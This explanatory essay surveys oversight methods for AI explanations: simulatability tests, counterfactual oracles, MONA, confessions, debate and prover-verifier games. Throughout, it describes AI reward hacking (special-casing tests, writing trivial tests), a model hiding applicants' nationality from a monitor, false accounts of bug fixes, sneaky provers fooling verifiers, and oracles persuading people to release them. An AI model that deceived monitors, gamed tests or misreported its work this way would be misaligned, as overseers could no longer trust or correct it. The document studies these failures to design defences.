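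In the Quizbowl games, the aids stayed on the screen while people played. So the scores show that players did better with help, but not that they learned anything they could use without it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn something new from an AI that played chess far better than they did. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Before it moves, it considers many possible sequences of moves. The researchers compared the sequence it chose with worse ones it had considered, and looked for patterns in its internal activity that were stronger throughout the chosen sequence. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

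The researchers first checked whether they could teach the candidate concepts to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the relevant positions. They trained it on example positions for a concept and then tested it on positions it had not seen. As a control, they trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

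The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages. They first solved puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each stage had four puzzles per concept. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random, gave no verbal explanations, and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

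| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51, a gain of 22 percentage points. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because an average of 0.85 across 8 improvements, 3 ties and 2 declines implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much narrower margin.

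The human part of the study also had no control group. Only the AI student had a comparison with random positions, so nobody knows how much the grandmasters would have improved after studying AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. They might have learned only that the right answer tends to look strange. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

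*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes in more detail what the players did and didn't learn. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the idea clever and improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4 on this concept.

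Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. After studying one of AlphaZero's continuations, a grandmaster wrote that it "seems convincing to me". In a new position, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because it let Black try to keep an extra pawn. Even one of the world's best players could be convinced by an example without being able to apply its idea. The test could also miss real learning, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose a different one and got no credit.

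AlphaZero had chosen its moves only to win games, and the researchers used an AI student to decide which concepts to teach the grandmasters. The study therefore suggests that people can learn from an AI that was not trained to influence them. It gives no evidence about an AI rewarded for raising people's test scores.

Been Kim, one of the chess researchers, has since proposed with other colleagues a more interactive kind of teaching, which they call agentic interpretability (2025). A language model would explain itself in a conversation, work out what the user knows, and use that to help her understand the model better. Kim and colleagues accept that this suits a cooperative model better than one that might be deceptive, and that it is hard to evaluate because the user's responses are part of the process. A deceptive model could use what it learns about the user to mislead her, so her understanding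 would have to be tested outside the conversation.

### Passing without explaining

A false explanation can predict well on the questions asked. Suppose the AI tells the programmer that its code treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, when the code applies the full calendar rule, under which 2100 is not a leap year. The false explanation gives the right prediction for every date from now until the end of February 2100, so she will answer every question correctly unless one asks about a later date. This mistake would hardly matter to a billing program, but an explanation that is wrong about one customer in a thousand could matter, and it would pass most tests just as easily.

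The test of the billing code also can't reveal that the AI tried forty changes rather than diagnosing the bug as it claimed, since both accounts lead to the same predictions about due dates. The colleague would have to ask about the AI instead of the code. He could give the AI another bug, ask the programmer to predict whether it will find the cause or keep trying changes until the tests pass, and then check her prediction against a record of its attempts. A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, either. As Chen and colleagues point out, a printout of all the numbers inside a model would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict anything.

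If the AI knows or can guess the questions used to test a reader's understanding, it can list the answers or explain only the cases likely to come up. Keeping the questions secret helps at first, but an AI trained on many rounds of them will learn what people usually ask. Any test also becomes less reliable if developers keep selecting AIs that pass it.

A test also needs known answers. These are easier to get for simulatability than for most other tests, because the answer is whatever the code or the AI does, and someone can usually run it to see. They are harder to get when the AI proposes a plan with irreversible effects, since the user needs to understand the consequences before anyone has observed them. If philosophers graded the AI's arguments about future generations, a test could measure how well they understood an argument or could predict what the AI would argue next, but not whether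 the conclusion was true.

Finally, an AI that chooses the explanation with the highest gain is still choosing it for its effect on the listener, as it would with an approval score. Here, though, it usually has to make her predictions more accurate to succeed, so changing how she feels about the explanation is not enough. But if the AI also writes the code, it can raise the score by making the code easier to predict and less correct. For example, a function that returned 1 January for every invoice would earn full marks. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by training only the explanations to help the listener, and not the answers she had to predict. An AI that talks to her before the test could also withhold information to keep her starting accuracy low, which would make its eventual explanation look more useful. Measuring the starting accuracy of someone who has not been talking to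 the AI would prevent this.

### Who should choose the questions, and when?

Chen and colleagues recommend that a model's users and developers decide which kinds of question they care about. This matters because a test like the one in their own experiment can miss what an explanation leaves out. Language models wrote the questions after reading the explanation, and the researchers then dropped every question that the explanation didn't settle. If an AI fails to mention the customer with a different calendar, its explanation doesn't score lower for precision, because no question about that customer counts. The explanation might score lower for generality, but only if the remaining questions were less varied.

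The programmer's colleague should therefore write some of the questions before the AI explains anything. He can base them on the list of requirements and on real invoices, including those of unusual customers. These questions can reveal what the AI left out. He has to write the others after reading the message, because they test its specific claims. For example, if the AI reports that it treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, he should ask about 2100. The AI shouldn't see any of the questions until it can no longer change its message, and the programmer shouldn't see them until she is ready to answer.

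He could measure the gain without repeating any questions by giving her a random half before she reads the message and the rest after, much as the chess researchers did. With 20 questions, however, a rise from 7 out of 10 to 9 out of 10 could easily be luck. A developer can compare explainers by averaging the gain over hundreds of messages and listeners, but for a single message, the programmer will learn more from the questions she got wrong. If she confidently predicts the wrong due date for 29 February 2032, the code doesn't work the way she thought, and she should find out why before she accepts the change.

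## Can the listener's reaction be kept out of the AI's objective?

An AI scored on an understanding test still chooses its explanation for the effect on the reader. Some designs try to avoid this by basing the score on something else, such as a model of the listener, cases where nobody reads the answer, or a judgment made before the answer has had any effect. Developers can also leave the explanation out of the score.

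### A listener who never changes

In Yudkowsky's example of user maximization, the AI loses its reason to influence the user's instructions once the formula holds them constant. A developer can do something similar with explanations by replacing the real listener with a fixed model of one, such as a program that reads an explanation and guesses what the AI did. The explainer can't tire this program out or gradually win its trust, because nothing the explainer does changes it.

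One way to build such a score comes from the study of language, where the rational speech act framework treats speakers and listeners as people who reason about each other. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the framework with Bob, who wants to tell Alice which of three friends he has in mind. One has glasses and a hat, one has only glasses, and one has neither.

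Suppose Bob can say only "glasses" or "hat". A listener who took him literally would give each of the two friends with glasses a probability of 1/2 on hearing "glasses", and would identify one friend for certain on hearing "hat". If Bob chooses his words in proportion to how well they would inform this literal listener, he describes the friend with both as "hat" two thirds of the time and as "glasses" one third of the time. He always says "glasses" for the friend with only glasses. Alice can work this out, so when she hears "glasses" she gives the friend with only glasses a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 3/4.

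Teneggi and colleagues used this idea to explain the output of image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Their explainer makes a short list of claims about a picture, such as the colour of a bird's head. A second program, the listener, sees only the claims and guesses how the classifier labelled the picture. The researchers ranked explanations by

score = fidelity + *α* × (listener's probability for the classifier's answer).

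Fidelity is roughly the share of the claims that are true of the picture, and *α* sets how much the listener counts. In a set of pictures covering 200 bird species, the listener guessed the classifier's answer for 13.5 percent of pictures with *α* at 0 and 52.8 percent with *α* at 0.2. On chest X-rays with two possible answers, its accuracy rose from 84.6 to 98.7 percent. Forty people also tried to identify birds from the claims alone, choosing from five species, and they too did better with explanations that took the listener into account. However, the comparison favoured these explanations, because the researchers had picked species on which the listener programs did well with them.

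The fidelity term limits how much the explainer can gain by lying. In a list of six claims, replacing a true one with a false one lowers the fidelity score by 1/6 of a point. At *α* = 0.2, this increases the total score only if it raises the listener's probability for the classifier's answer by more than 0.83. The limit is weaker for true statements that some feature is absent, because these received only 0.4 times as much credit in the experiments. Replacing one of them with a false claim increases the total score if it raises the probability by more than 0.33.

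Someone also has to know which claims are true. A computer could check the billing AI's claims about what its code returns for particular dates, but not its claim to have diagnosed the bug. Even for the pictures, fidelity measures whether the claims fit the picture, not whether the classifier relied on those features.

Teneggi and colleagues retrained the listener after each round of training for the explainer, so the two programs could have come to use certain combinations of true claims as a private code. Hase and colleagues had warned of a similar risk. *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* suggests a stricter setup. A developer would first train a listener on explanations written by people and freeze it, then train an explainer to help the frozen listener guess correctly, with a penalty for straying too far from how people explain things.

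Even a frozen listener has weaknesses that an explainer can find. Arbital's list of value-alignment subjects includes "Hypothetical user maximization" directly below the entry for user maximization. The list doesn't explain the term, but the name suggests that an AI can optimize an imagined user much as it can optimize a real one.

Suppose a simulated copy of the programmer rates a million candidate messages about the billing fix, forgetting each one before it reads the next. The AI then sends the real programmer the message the copy rated highest. The AI can't change the copy this way, but it still finds the message that works best on someone exactly like her. A more accurate copy makes this worse, because any trick that works on the copy will also work on her. If the copy is crude, the chosen message may exploit flaws she doesn't have and seem odd to her.

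A fixed listener therefore removes the AI's reason to change the programmer over time, but not its reason to exploit the weaknesses she already has. Scoring the copy's answers to test questions instead of the ratings it gives would help, as it does with real people, but such a score has the same limits as any test of understanding.

### An answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, score an oracle's answers without involving the real reader. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one answer it could give would lead people to release it. They then ask how it could have a reason to give useful answers but no reason to give one that would get it released.

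Their experiment shows the problem on a small scale. A program forecasts the profits of invented companies, and investors and customers react to its forecasts. If nobody reads the forecast, one of these companies earns 6. If people do read it, the company earns 70 percent of that plus 60 percent of whatever the program predicted. A forecast of 6 therefore leads to a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A program rewarded for accuracy would do best to forecast 10.5, because the company would then earn 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would be perfectly accurate, but only because it had raised the profit by 75 percent, from 6 to 10.5.

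The counterfactual oracle avoids this by using two kinds of episode. In an ordinary episode, someone asks the oracle to forecast the company's profit, and it answers 6. It receives a reward of 0, as it would for any answer, and shuts down. People read the forecast only after it has shut down. The company later earns 7.8, but nobody scores the oracle on that result.

Now and then, at random, an erased episode takes place. The question is the same and the oracle again answers 6, but an automatic system hides the answer from everyone. The system waits until the company reports its profit, which is 6 because nobody has reacted to a forecast, and then calculates the reward. One suitable formula is

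reward = 2 × profit × forecast − forecast².

The forecast of 6 earns 36 points. A forecast of 10.5 would have earned only 15.75, because this time making the forecast could not have caused it to come true.

If *q* is the chance of an erased episode, the oracle's expected reward is *q* times its expected score in such an episode. The size of *q* doesn't affect the best answer, which is the profit to expect if nobody reads the forecast. The oracle therefore gains nothing by influencing readers.

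In the experiment, a small neural network learned to forecast the erased episodes almost perfectly. Its forecasts stayed wrong for the episodes that people read, as intended. The network learned only from erased episodes, so if these made up 1 percent of the total, it would need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples.

The design suits warnings well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted harm. Suppose the programmer asks how many customers will dispute their invoices in March if she accepts the AI's change. If she never saw an answer, 40 would dispute them. If she reads "40", she repairs the code and only 2 do. An oracle scored on what happened after she read its answer would be penalized for this useful warning, but a counterfactual oracle has an incentive to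 give it.

In an erased episode, however, she gets no warning, and 40 customers may have to dispute their bills. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning. No real answer is erased, but the answers then depend on how well the AI imagines a world in which nobody reads them.

The main objection is that few explanations fit this design, because an automatic system has to be able to score the answer without anyone reading it. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work only makes sense if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer.

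Predictions can meet these conditions, but an explanation is meant to change what its reader understands, and nobody reads it in an erased episode. A fixed model of the listener could read it instead, but then the AI would again be optimizing for a modelled listener's reaction. The programmer might do better to collect predictions about many invoices and work out the rule herself.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest an oracle that can choose only from a short list of approved answers. A five-bit answer, for instance, is one of 32 possibilities. This gives the oracle little room to persuade, but also prevents it from giving reasons. Asking two such oracles for five bits each to get a longer answer isn't safe unless people can check and reward each part separately, because two harmless halves might combine into a harmful message.

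### Approval without later influence

Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent, which picks whichever action its operator would consider good "upon reflection". The agent still maximizes approval, but it goes by how she would judge the action itself and gets no credit for anything the action later does to her judgment. If she would reject the plan "talk me into liking this", the agent drops the plan, even if it would have worked.

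This gives much less protection when the action is an explanation. The operator can read a description of a plan to repaint a car and reject it before the work starts. But she or a simulation of her has to read a message to judge it, and by then it has already had its effect.

In what appears to be his comment under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* page, Yudkowsky expects an approval-directed agent to seek out proposals that its operator would accept by mistake, including one that would kill her. The AI would correctly predict her approval, so better predictions wouldn't help. He adds that Christiano would probably answer by describing another safeguard, and that the two could go back and forth without settling the matter.

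Christiano expected most prediction errors to be harmless, and he thought an AI that predicted her instructions was unlikely to predict one that would obviously lead to her death. But he accepted that something could go wrong if the AI optimized its plans to avoid her objections, and he thought it should never do that. So the disagreement depends partly on whether the AI only predicts what she would say or also searches for proposals she would approve. An explainer that writes 1,000 drafts and sends the one with the highest predicted approval is searching, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to it.

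Yudkowsky also describes how an AI can miss an objection without searching for a way around it. Suppose a person has a 1 percent chance of raising an important objection in each round of instructions. In any single round, the best guess is that she won't raise it. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance that she would raise it at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the AI always acts on her most likely reaction instead of asking her, she never gets to raise it.

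### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", turns this idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace those later rewards with a forecast:

ordinary credit = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA credit = reward now + rater's estimate of the action's future usefulness.

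The rater can take as long as she likes to make the estimate. She can consult experts, set up a prediction market or run a research project, but she must not look at what the action led to.

In one of their experiments, which resembles the billing example, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. It earns a reward for valid tests, whether or not they are thorough. Suppose valid tests earn 1 point and code that passes them earns another. If the model's code passes thorough tests 60 percent of the time and trivial ones 95 percent, ordinary training gives an expected total of 1.60 points for thorough tests and 1.95 for trivial ones.

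Under MONA, the code's later success adds nothing to the model's reward for writing the tests. If the rater expects thorough tests to be more useful and gives them 0.8 points against 0.2 for trivial ones, thorough tests lead to a score of 1.8 and trivial ones to 1.2. Even if she can't tell the two apart and gives both 0.5, the model has no reason to prefer the trivial ones. MONA can therefore remove the incentive for a trick that the rater would never notice. These numbers are invented, but the real experiment showed the same pattern. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it received less measured reward but wrote better code.

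In another experiment, the model summarized loan applications and then decided from the summary alone whether to lend. In the artificial data, an applicant's nationality predicted repayment perfectly, while cash flow predicted it in only 70 percent of cases. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its summaries in a form the monitor missed, and its decisions were almost always right. The model trained with MONA was right about 70 percent of the time, close to the best it could do without nationality.

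MONA would help most when an AI explains its work to the same person over a long period. Suppose the AI sends the programmer messages every day for a week. If ordinary training rewarded the whole week together, it could reward Monday's message for teaching her to stop running her own tests, because she would then approve Friday's message more easily. MONA does not reward Monday's message for its effect on Friday's approval.

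The AI still has an incentive to make Friday's message convincing. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA the AI has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but they also say it has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. For example, MONA can't stop a chatbot from flattering a user within a single reply.

The same weakness showed up in the test-writing experiment. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in *MONA*, their blog post about the method, that the model sometimes wrote one long chain of conditions that special-cased every test. The researchers made this trick less rewarding by penalizing overlong functions. MONA lets the AI explain its action before the rater decides, but the paper warns that this can make tricks within a single step more likely.

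One suggestion in the discussion under the post is that raters should judge each step by whether they can follow it as well as by how much progress it makes. They would mark down a leap they couldn't follow, even a correct one, and prefer several steps that each made sense. This could make the AI's work easier to check, but it could also reward steps that only feel clear.

MONA's rule against looking at outcomes also creates a problem for tests of understanding. The programmer's quiz answers are a consequence of the message, so a strict version of MONA couldn't use them as a reward. The rater would have to predict how much the message would teach the programmer. Another participant in the discussion recommends letting the rater see the immediate result of each action, to avoid simple errors. That might allow a quiz right after the message, but the AI would again be scored on how the message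 affected the reader.

MONA also loses good ideas that no rater can recognize. The paper's example is the 37th move in a 2016 game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. A rater asked to approve it in advance would probably have refused. Farquhar and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for AI that is far more capable than people, but they don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

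It is also unclear how well MONA works with imperfect raters. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied the simplest of the original experiments, in which a program moves boxes on a small grid and can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the data released with MONA, the ordinarily trained program cheated in 91.5 percent of runs. With MONA and exactly calculated approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of runs.

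Heath then replaced the exact approval with a program that had learned to estimate it. The best version never cheated either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of runs. His programs trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they may not have had time to learn the task or how to cheat. This small pilot doesn't show whether learned approval would stay safe with full training.

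### Reports with a separate reward, or none

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to reward a model's report on its work separately from the work itself. After the model answers, it is asked for a "confession", an account of where it did and didn't follow its instructions. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

Separating the rewards gives the AI a reason to admit what it did. Suppose the billing AI has special-cased the tests and earned 1 point because they pass. Its confession earns another point if it appears honest, whether it admits or denies the trick, and the grader catches a false denial with probability *p*. With separate rewards, an admission brings the total to 2 and a denial brings it to 2 − *p* on average, so admitting the trick scores higher whenever *p* is above zero.

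If an admission made the AI lose the point for its tests, the AI would get only 1 point in total. A denial would earn 2 points if it succeeded and 0 if the grader caught it, or 2 × (1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the probability that the grader catches it. Lying would then earn more points on average unless the grader caught at least half of the lies. Developers can also undo the separation later by using confessions to decide which answers to penalize.

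OpenAI reported that its model often confessed to faults it had hidden in its main answer, and that training improved this modestly. The main objection is that the AI can still fool the grader. It might learn to admit a small fault convincingly and leave out a large one. It also can't confess to a mistake it doesn't know about. An honest AI that unknowingly misread the leap-year rule will report that it followed every instruction.

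Developers can go further and give no reward for some of what the model writes. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see this text during reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks innocent can teach it to hide what it is doing instead of stopping, as the loan model did when it hid the applicants' nationality.

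If graders never see a model's reasoning, training does not directly reward the model for making that reasoning please them. The reasoning may still pick up habits from the answers that graders do reward, since the same network writes both. Hiding it from graders also does not guarantee that it states the model's real reasons. It may be long, repetitive and full of abandoned ideas, because the model has not been rewarded for making it readable.

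Developers could make such text clearer without rewarding its effect on the programmer by training the AI to imitate explanations that people gave in good faith, like the spoken ones that Graeber and colleagues collected. The AI's objective would then be to match the examples instead of influencing a listener. But it would probably copy people's persuasive habits too, and there are no human examples to imitate for ideas that no person has had.

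Another model could summarize the raw reasoning, but training it on the programmer's ratings would again reward persuasion. Her colleague could instead compare a sample of the summaries with the full text and reward the model for including everything important, whether or not the programmer liked the result. This is easier than judging an explanation with no record to check it against, although he too could miss things in a very long record.

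How clear the text has to be depends on the task. A plain log of the billing AI's work would list its forty changes, the test results after each one, and the lines it kept. It would be dull, but it would show the programmer that the AI had never diagnosed the bug. She would struggle much more to follow an account of a new moral theory, or of why a strange plan is safe, if the AI wrote it without being rewarded for her reaction. For these cases, Byrnes wants an explainer that cares whether people understand, but nobody has shown how to get one without also giving it a reason to persuade.

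## Can an opponent or a verifier keep an explainer honest?

Developers can also put no limit on how persuasive an explainer is, as long as they train another system to expose false explanations. This could be a second AI that argues against the explainer, or a program that learns to tell sound explanations from convincing fakes. The listener's reaction still counts toward the explainer's score, but a false explanation that is easy to expose no longer scores high.

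### Experts who don't care

Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, by Paul Christiano, asks whether this could work in principle. Christiano considers defining an action as good to the extent that a person would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. This definition is easier to apply than one based on ideal reflection. But AIs would write the explanations to be as compelling as possible, so the definition works only if good actions still get more compelling explanations than bad ones. An AI might also reach correct conclusions that it couldn't justify to a person.

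The AI systems of the time couldn't explain themselves well enough for experiments, so Christiano proposed studying people. A few experts, such as physicists, would advise a user who knows little about their field and has little time. The experts wouldn't care about her or the truth, and she could control only what they were rewarded for. For example, she could ask one expert for a recommendation, have a second argue against it, and reward whichever was more persuasive. The method would succeed if her decisions were nearly as good as those of experts who did care.

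He warned that results with people might not carry over to AI. Even a very sophisticated AI may lack some abilities that human experts have, including the ability to explain itself. It may also be further ahead of the user than a physicist would be, and may think in ways that are much stranger to her. Human experts may also be too polite, or too bad at deception, to test the method hard.

### A debate about the leap-year fix

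Irving and colleagues, including Christiano, turned the two-expert arrangement into a training method called debate. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which one gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses.

In the billing example, the explainer says that the change corrects the leap-year rule for every date, and the opponent says that it doesn't. The explainer points out that the whole test suite passes, including the tests around 29 February. The opponent replies that the code returns stored answers for the dates in those tests. The explainer says that the stored answers only save time, and that a general rule handles all other dates. The opponent answers that the general rule is still the old one, which gives a due date of 31 March for an invoice dated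 29 February 2032, when the correct date is 30 March.

The programmer runs the code on that one date. If it returns 31 March, the opponent wins. If it returns 30 March, the opponent has invented a fault and loses. She can settle the matter without reading the whole change because each side kept choosing the statement it expected the other to find hardest to answer. Irving and colleagues require the two sides to stay on a single line of argument, so an opponent that switched from the stored dates to another file would concede.

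Debate can also reduce a very large question to one that a person can check. Suppose the explainer says how many of the company's 1,048,576 past invoices the old code dated wrongly. The programmer can't count them, so the explainer must also give the number for each half of the invoices. If the total is wrong and the two numbers add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. After 20 rounds of halving, one invoice is left, and the programmer checks it by hand.

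Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers. They prove that when the debaters play perfectly, debate lets a judge with limited time settle a much larger class of problems (PSPACE, in computer science terms) than she could by checking a written proof (NP). They call the result an analogy, because people misjudge things and no real AI can solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Is a lie harder to defend than to refute?

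Debate rests on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

In a simple model, the opponent defeats a false explanation with probability *c* and a true one with probability *f*. The explainer wins with probability 1 − *f* if it tells the truth and 1 − *c* if it lies, so it wins more often by telling the truth whenever *c* is greater than *f*. When the explainer wins, the programmer should multiply her odds that the fix is real by (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *c*), which is 3 if *c* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.1. If *c* and *f* are equal, she learns nothing from the result, even if the debate was good.

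*c* should be well above *f* for claims about the code, because she can run the code on the disputed date, but it may not be for claims she can't test. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which studied single persuaders, found that arguing for the truth gave language models less of an advantage than it gave people. It also suggests that this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive.

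### How better persuaders helped the judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they couldn't read. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo that had read the story argued for different answers. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

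| Judge | Correct with no help | Correct with one consultant | Correct with two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone who has to accept or reject a single model's answer is the judge in a consultancy, a setup with one consultant. The programmer is normally in this position.

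Khan and colleagues then made the AIs more persuasive, mainly by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and send the one that another model rated most persuasive. This kind of selection favours persuasion over truth. The added persuasiveness made language-model judges less accurate when they heard a lone consultant, but more accurate when they heard a debate.

These results are consistent. Khan and colleagues gave the debaters ratings like those of chess players. Let *G* be the number of points by which a model's rating is higher when it argues for the right answer than when it argues for the wrong one. When two copies of the model meet, the judge should be right with probability

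1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*G*/400)).

General persuasive skill raises both sides' ratings equally and cancels out of the formula, so accuracy depends only on the gap between the ratings, *G*. A gap of 100 points gives 64 percent accuracy and a gap of 200 gives 76 percent. In the experiment, *G* was larger for the more persuasive models.

With a lone consultant, nothing offsets general skill at persuasion. Suppose selection raises the share of right answers that the judge accepts from 80 to 90 percent, and the share of wrong answers from 40 to 70 percent. Her accuracy falls from (80 + 60) ÷ 2 = 70 percent to (90 + 30) ÷ 2 = 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but selection did help consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers, so they had more room to improve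 at defending wrong ones.

*G* may not grow with persuasiveness in other settings. The debaters here could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or not. Khan and colleagues note that without this tool, a debater could have made up a different story in which its answer was correct. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater arguing for the right answer made a weak case, often with badly chosen quotations.

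Reedi's bachelor's thesis, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, found a similar link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Reedi repeatedly selected the debating instructions that won most often, and found a correlation of 0.892 between their ratings and the accuracy of a language-model judge, but on only ten questions. In a run with 100 questions, instructions based on rational argument led for most of the 20 rounds of selection, but instructions based on deception overtook them in the last two rounds.

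### Judges who can see the evidence

Much of the benefit in Khan's experiment could have come from debaters finding passages for a judge who hadn't read the story. The programmer can read the code, so her problem is evaluating evidence she already has. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this situation with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model that could see everything decided whether the answer was right.

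Judges did better with debate than when they heard the proposer alone in three of five pairings of models, including one in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6. In these three pairings, debate raised the judges' score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings.

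Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions failed in the two pairings where debate brought no gain, and the judges in those pairings checked far less often once a critic had spoken. A critic can therefore make a judge less careful. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions as a rule.

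A single critique gave most of the benefit, and letting the two sides answer each other added nothing measurable. So the programmer may not need a full debate and could instead ask a second AI for its best objection to the billing fix, then test that objection herself. The exchange might still matter during training, which the experiment didn't cover, because an explainer trained against objections could learn to avoid claims it can't defend.

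The evidence on human judges is less clear. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to only 57.6 percent after a debate. On related subtopics, it rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. This second increase had a *p*-value of 1.0, so it is not evidence that the benefit carries over, although the paper describes it that way.

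*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that debate is too demanding for judges who are much weaker than the AIs. In its method, the AIs work together to reduce their disagreement to simple claims that the judge can verify, much as the billing debate came down to a single date. This only works if the AIs disagree, so it can't catch a mistake they all make.

### Practising against a small verifier

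In a debate, the programmer has to hear an opponent each time. A prover-verifier game instead trains the explainer against an opponent beforehand, so she receives only one explanation. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems.

For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a model only to get the right answers. It improved, but it started to solve each problem in several ways at once and eventually wrote text that was largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones.

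The game adds a verifier, a small model that learns to predict whether a solution is correct. In the main experiments, its training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the larger model's. The larger model, called the prover, earns rewards for solutions that convince the verifier. These must be correct when it plays the helpful prover and incorrect when it plays the sneaky prover. The convincing incorrect solutions then go into the verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work in the next round.

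In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover got 36 by claiming that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it had made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and correctly calculated that 5 × 15 = 75. A checker who only followed the arithmetic would have missed this error.

As training went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well on these solutions as on the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. They became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, the method also produces a model skilled at deception, which its developers have to keep away from users.

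Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. They continued each round until fewer than a fifth of the prover's solutions were right. Retraining the verifier on the results made it harder to fool, but the contractors did not get significantly better at judging the solutions in later rounds. This result also comes from a flawed pilot. The verifier seems to help mainly when the reward also depends on the correct answer, so the method needs problems with known answers. The billing AI could train on bugs with known fixes, but the philosophers who grade arguments about future generations have no known answers to use.

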